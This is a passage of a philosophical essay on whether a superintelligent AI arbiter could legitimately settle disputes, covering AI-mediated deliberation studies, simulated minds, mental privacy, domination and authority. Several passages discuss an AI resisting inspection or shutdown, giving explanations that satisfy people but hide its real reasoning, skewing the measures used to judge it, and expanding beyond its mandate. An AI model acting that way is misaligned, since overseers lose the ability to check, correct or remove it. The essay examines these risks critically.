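The participants in these studies had to write down their opinions and judge the results. An arbiter that settled every dispute on Earth couldn't ask for that much of everyone's time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and takes part in discussions on their behalf. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, and it interviews them about that topic before taking part. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank one another's proposals.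 When the paper was written, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

Agents that wrote from memory produced more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, but it suggests that the agents may have been expressing the language model's views more than their users'.

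Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI models as judges. The website's own method did best at producing statements that the agents would recognise as theirs. But the two judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale for how easily a policymaker could act on them. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to statements from a model that the researchers had simply told to be specific. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't easily be both representative and practical, because naming a deadline or a responsible official gives somebody a reason to object.

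But the two judges disagreed about how representative the specific statements were. One preferred them to an ordinary summary in 26 percent of clear comparisons, and the other in 87 percent. People might disagree with both judges.

Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted opinions through the site's own agents revised any of them. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have checked what their agents had submitted.

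### Endorsing a statement and deciding a conflict

A statement can win broad support by leaving the dispute unresolved. The townspeople, farmers and taxpayers might all endorse "The region needs both reliable electricity and enough water in June, and nobody should bear an unfair share of the cost." Agreeing on this might calm people down and lead an engineer to think of a design that all three groups prefer. But if no such design exists, somebody still has to decide whether to build the dam.

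A list of five statements can include one for each group, but only one dam can be built at a given spot on the river. Endorsing a statement in the British experiments also had no practical consequences for the participants. Nobody lost a farm by doing so, and anyone who disliked the result could carry on as before. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that the Habermas Machine relies on people giving their opinions sincerely, and asks whether they would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. The system's output is meant as a proposal for people to accept, change or reject, not as binding policy.

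An arbiter could use a machine like this to look for agreement before it judged. It would need a further rule for cases where people go on disagreeing, which are the cases people want an arbiter for. It can't learn from a draft, however well written, whether to multiply the farmers' numbers by 1.1.

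## Consent, privacy and the right to rule

Even if a superintelligence models people accurately, weighs their wishes as fairly as anyone could, and wants them to do well, it might still wrong them by modelling them, or by ruling them at all.

### The people inside the model

The machine could predict how the farmers would react to a late flood by running detailed copies of them through a simulated June. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky warned that the most accurate model of a person may itself be a person. A good enough model of Yudkowsky, if asked who it was, would reply that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason that he does. It could matter morally without being him, as long as it was somebody. An AI may test many models and discard those that predict badly, and if those models are people, discarding them could kill them.

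In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a machine that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them once it has learned what it can. He called this "mind crime". The machine could do enormous harm without affecting anything outside its own computers. Arbital adds that even a trivial task might lead a machine to model minds, because reading the directions on a toaster oven means working out what another mind intended.

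A kind arbiter would have a strong reason to run such tests, since it would want the settlement that hurt people least. If it tried 100 settlements on copies of 20,000 farmers, it would run 2 million copies. Even if there were only a 1 percent chance that the copies were conscious, the expected number of conscious people would be 20,000, as many as live below the dam. Probably either all the copies would be conscious or none would, so the arbiter would be taking a 1 percent risk of wronging 2 million people.

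Yudkowsky's remedy is a test he calls a nonperson predicate, which returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for a given program. It may return "don't know" for something as simple as a pocket calculator, but it must never clear a person. The AI would run only the models that the test had cleared. The difficulty is that a useful test must clear programs complicated enough to predict people, and Yudkowsky said he had no test that could do this.

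A reader asked why the programmers had to solve this problem when a superintelligent machine could solve it later. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Another reader suggested that it could still reason abstractly about a forbidden model, as an engineer can work out that a bridge would collapse without building it. Such reasoning might be enough for many of the arbiter's questions, but it would have to pass the test too.

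The machine could also run the copies and treat them well. In a 2014 article on the ethics of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulation can feel whatever the original brain could, and suggested giving it simulated painkillers. But a copy that can't feel distress is poor evidence of how distressing a verdict would be. A farmer could volunteer before the machine copied him, and the copy would remember volunteering. Human volunteers can leave an experiment when it becomes unbearable, though. If the copies could leave too, the machine would lose its results in the worst cases, which it most needs to know about.

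*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) discusses rules to protect minds inside an AI's mind. Enforcing these rules would require someone to inspect the AI. Human inspectors could do this with an ordinary company's system, but they could inspect an arbiter more powerful than themselves only if it let them.

Some philosophers think none of this matters because simulations can't be conscious. John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, hold that a conventional computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a brain perfectly. The usual reply to Searle is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, but nobody has shown whether the same is true of consciousness.

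*The Interests of Digital Minds* compares treating this doubt as permission to proceed to two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One hears what may be knocking from inside. The other asks whether he is sure it isn't the wind. When the first says he isn't, the other tells him to start pumping in the gas. The comparison is fair as long as checking is easy. If the arbiter could get nearly as good an answer by asking the farmers, it would have little justification for running the copies.

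### The people outside it

The living farmers have their own complaint if the machine reads their minds without permission. *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, proposes a right to mental privacy. The case for making this a separate right is that people can't choose which signals their brains give off the way they can usually choose what to say or write. The paper also proposes rights to cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which would let people refuse devices that act on the brain and protect them from harmful or personality-changing interference.

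Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, defends a broad right to cognitive liberty in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). She treats freedom of thought as absolute but thinks other interests can sometimes outweigh mental privacy. On this view, an arbiter might be allowed to read a mind for a very strong reason but could never punish anyone for a thought.

Governments have begun to act on these ideas. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which an expert group co-chaired by Farahany had drafted. The recommendation isn't legally binding, and it covers brain recordings and other data that reveal mental states.

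The second kind of data matters more for the arbiter, because a predictive model doesn't need a brain scan. If 99 farmers let the machine interview them and the hundredth refuses, it can still predict a good deal about him from the others. Most of the accuracy of the simulations of 1,052 Americans came from a few broad traits, so someone who refused the interview would have kept rather little private. A right to refuse protects people much less than it seems, unless it also limits what the machine may infer about them from other people's data.

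One reply is that nobody is harmed if no human sees what the machine reads. The American judge Richard Posner made a similar argument about electronic surveillance in the *Washington Post* in 2005. He wrote that a computer sifting through private data can't invade anyone's privacy because it isn't sentient, and that the sifting keeps people from seeing most of the data.

The argument that a machine reading your messages is less invasive than a person reading them works fairly well for embarrassment. A man who would be mortified if his wife read his emails may not care that a spam filter has scanned them. But a superintelligent arbiter would understand the emails better than his wife would, and it might be sentient.

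The machine can also harm people by using what it reads, even if no human sees their thoughts. When it suggests a price for the June water, for example, it could pick a figure just below the most that the farmers would pay.

Posner's argument is more convincing if the machine looks for one thing and forgets the rest. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a dog sniffing luggage for drugs isn't a search, because it reveals only whether drugs are there. A machine could similarly report plans to release a plague and nothing else. Even if it raised no false alarms, people who knew about it might stop letting themselves think freely. A novelist may need to imagine a poisoning in detail, and a wife may need to spend an evening hating her husband before she realizes that she doesn't hate him.

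In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, artificial intelligences called Minds run a rich and easygoing civilisation. They can read human brains, but nearly all of them consider doing so obscene. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* reads them anyway, and the other ships shun it and give it a crude nickname. It uses its ability to investigate genocide, and it makes one elderly perpetrator dream about what his victims suffered.

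Banks shows a drawback of mental privacy, since the old man would probably have escaped if the ship had respected the taboo on reading minds. The taboo depends on there being many Minds, which can shun any Mind that breaks it. A single arbiter would have no equals to shun it, so its builders would have to make it respect mental privacy for its own sake, and people would have trouble finding out whether it did.

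### A kind master

Even an arbiter that never read a mind would have power over everyone. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, holds that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with their choices at will. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he imagines a choice as a set of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. You can go through any door you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the American colonists, who complained that a parliament able to take one penny from them could also take their last.

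Pettit compares his theory with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. For Hobbes, you are unfree when anything stops you from doing what you want. For Berlin, you are unfree when another person closes off any option, even one you don't want. The table applies the three theories to a farmer and the only road out of the valley.

| What happens | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arbiter closes the road, and he wants to leave | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
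| The arbiter closes the road, but he wants to stay | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| The arbiter leaves the road open but could close it at will | Free | Free | Unfree |
| A landslide closes the road, and he wants to leave | Unfree | Free | Nobody dominates him, but he has no choice to make |

Berlin objected that, on Hobbes's account of freedom, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, and Pettit objected that you aren't free if a doorkeeper can close them at will. Someone can also interfere with you without dominating you. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a stranger on the Metro who unknowingly takes the seat you wanted, which spoils your plan but doesn't make him your master.

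Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once remarked that computers might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Sparrow argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets. In Sparrow's view, people living under a superintelligence would fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. They would have good reason to flatter the machine in case its mood changed.

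Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere could be as reliable as a law of physics. If it were like a law of physics, it would belong in the last row of the table and would dominate nobody. Sparrow answers that people would still be at the mercy of a machine that never wanted to harm them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He would be satisfied only if its design made it impossible for the machine to want this, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence. A fixed set of motives would also be dangerous if the machine had a slightly wrong idea of what was good for people.

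Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere with anyone and nobody could overthrow him. Luck describes a future in which humans become decadent and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. They succeed in the version where their AI can't act against their interests, but in the other version it can, and it stops them. He thinks the second version is plainly better, so people should want as much freedom as possible, provided something good can still stop them from doing something terrible.

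This shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, which Sparrow could accept. It is less useful for ordinary disputes, where neither side is planning an atrocity. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them. But children grow up and leave, and the arbiter's subjects might never do so. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

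A better defence is that a minimal arbiter would dominate people less than existing states do. States tax, conscript and imprison their citizens, and several could destroy most of the world's cities within hours. Many people also live under the power of an employer or a violent husband. An arbiter that only prevented violence would free a wife from her husband's beatings and everyone from the threat of nuclear war. It would still have power over her, but it would otherwise leave her alone, and she might reasonably call that freedom.

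Pettit accepts part of this reasoning, since he thinks people need a state to protect them from one another. But he thinks they also need protection from the state, so citizens must share control of it through elections, courts, a free press and the right to protest. Someone who loses a political argument can then put it down to tough luck rather than a hostile will. By this standard the arbiter's restraint matters little, because a machine strong enough to stop every army could also close every road, even if it rarely did, and the wife could not vote it out.

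Pettit also says that a state doesn't dominate people merely by existing, because no one designed the worldwide system of states that makes it impossible to live outside one. This defense wouldn't apply to an arbiter, because somebody would have built it.

Even without an arbiter, citizens may not keep the control they have now. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. Governments have had to listen to their citizens to some extent because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, governments will need people less, and elections alone may not be enough to make them listen. The arbiter's defenders could then say that the alternative is a state that people no longer control either. This strengthens the case for the arbiter only because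 the alternative is worse, and the same risk would be at least as good a reason to slow down the replacement of people by AI.

### Why knowing better may not be enough

The arbiter's defenders might instead argue that it should rule because it would decide better than anyone else. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls this the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. But when someone claims a right to rule on these grounds, he answers, "what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know that you should stop drinking, but that doesn't give her the right to make you stop.

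In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "because I know best" seems a much better justification for power than "because there are more of us". Estlund argues that a claim to expertise can justify power only if it is acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view. Caplan objected that this came close to assuming from the start that democracy was right.

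Estlund's condition is easier to defend for human experts, because a reasonable person can suspect that they are biased or less expert than they say. An arbiter could remove some of these doubts by predicting earthquakes and curing diseases. It would have more trouble proving that it knew how much the graves in the valley should count against electricity for a city, since no later event would show that it had been right. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, argues that his objection doesn't rule out every form of government by the knowledgeable. It adds that the available options may depend on who decides. For example, farmers might look after the channels of a small dam they had chosen themselves, but let a better dam silt up if it had been imposed on them.

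In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to government by algorithm. He set aside worries about privacy and asked whether people could still understand and take part in decisions. He considered resisting such systems or accommodating them, for instance by enhancing people so that they could keep up. He doubted that either would work without people giving up other things they value about public decisions.

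Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, separates two reasons people might not understand a machine. They may lack the tools to see its reasoning, which engineers might fix, or they may see all of it and still be unable to follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a patient citizen can follow it because she thinks in roughly the same way the judge does. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible in the second way, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't.

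That seems too pessimistic for many disputes. The machine could design a smaller dam that spares the graves, and human engineers could check the design. The difficulty remains for verdicts that rest on a long chain of predictions, each too complicated for people to check.

### Raz and the arbitrator

The most promising answer to Estlund comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). One of Raz's main examples is an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute already have reasons that bear on who should win. The arbitrator weighs those reasons for them, and they follow her decision instead of their own opinions. Raz thought that authority is normally justified when obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. The farmers and the government both have reason to avoid a war over the river, so if a machine is better than they are at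 finding a fair settlement, they have reason to obey it.

But Raz's theory doesn't support a judge with the final say over everything. He accepted that some matters are more important to decide for yourself than to decide well, and choosing a husband is presumably one of them. Authority may also vary from person to person. A chemist who knows more than the government about a drug has less reason to accept its ruling on that drug. Very few people would know more than a superintelligence about anything, so expertise would protect fewer people from its authority than it protects from a government's now, but the limit on matters people should decide for themselves would still apply.

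People also need a way to tell that they would do better by obeying. Rost points out that they can judge a central bank by its record on inflation. But a superintelligent arbiter would change the world so much that it would be hard to say what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it. Rost thinks the arbiter might even be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good.

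Rare mistakes are hard to detect even with honest records. If an arbiter gives 300 verdicts without a serious mistake, people can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1 percent. If the rate were just under 1 percent and the arbiter settled a million disputes a year, it would get nearly 10,000 badly wrong.

*Authority and Expertise* finds a related problem with the idea that you should obey experts because your own judgment is unreliable. Obedience doesn't help if you are just as unreliable at choosing whom to obey. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter defends Raz's view that expertise can justify authority, but thinks that people must still answer to one another in politics because reliable expertise often isn't available. An arbiter might supply much of the missing expertise about facts, but it would be less help in deciding how to weigh one person's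 loss against another's.

### What consent, appeal, explanation and a fixed term would change

Some of these objections would be weaker if people agreed to the arbiter. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed. Some researchers go further and say nobody may build one without the explicit consent of all humanity.

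Unanimous consent is out of reach. If 99 percent of 8.2 billion people agreed, 82 million would still live under a ruler they had refused. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country, comparing it to telling a man who wakes up on a ship that he has accepted the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Under a global arbiter, people could not even move to a country with a different ruler.

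Consent also goes out of date. About half the people now alive were born in the past 31 years, so a referendum held 31 years ago would have included none of them. If the machine could model voters before they voted, it could predict what would persuade each of them to vote yes. Consent would mean most if people gave it before the machine had that ability and if they could withdraw it later.

A right of appeal would help people the machine had wronged, as long as someone else heard the case and could overturn the verdict. Rost describes a European Union procedure that lets national parliaments object to proposed laws. Twelve parliaments used it in 2012 against a proposal on the right to strike, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal. But the Commission said it did so because governments didn't support the proposal, and the rules allowed it to continue despite the parliaments' objections.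 Parliaments appealing to an arbiter would need more than a right to have it reconsider its decision.

A human court could be useful without understanding every one of the arbiter's verdicts. It could cancel a settlement and leave things as they were, for example if farmers showed that the arbiter had promised them water that never came. The court would sometimes cancel good verdicts because it didn't understand them. It would also need officials or machines that obeyed it over the arbiter, so the arbiter could no longer be the strongest power in every conflict.

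If the arbiter explained its verdict, the losing side could find mistakes. Pettit wants governments to justify laws by reasons that all sides consider relevant, and an arbiter could do the same by telling the farmers how much weight it had given to the graves. They might then point out that it had missed a second cemetery. But a machine that understands its audience could also give an explanation that satisfied them but had little to do with how it reached the verdict. The farmers would need their own experts, or a rival machine, to check the explanation.

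A fixed term would give people a way out if the arrangement went badly. The Romans appointed dictators for at most six months, and for a long time the dictators gave up their power. Rost thinks this worked because the dictators were only somewhat more powerful than other Romans and cared about their standing among them. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators had to kill him to end his rule. A superintelligent arbiter might have no such peers and be much harder to shut down.

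The arbiter's power might also grow during the term. Rost expects parliaments to give it more work because it does the first job well, and crises to push it beyond its mandate. By the end of ten years, the human judges might have retired without training successors, and voters would renew the arbiter because they had no working alternative. To avoid this lock-in, people could send one dispute in ten, chosen at random, to human courts throughout the term. The courts would stay in practice, and comparing their results with the arbiter's would provide some of the evidence that Raz's theory requires. Some people sent to the human courts would get worse verdicts than the arbiter would have given them, and they would have good reason to complain.
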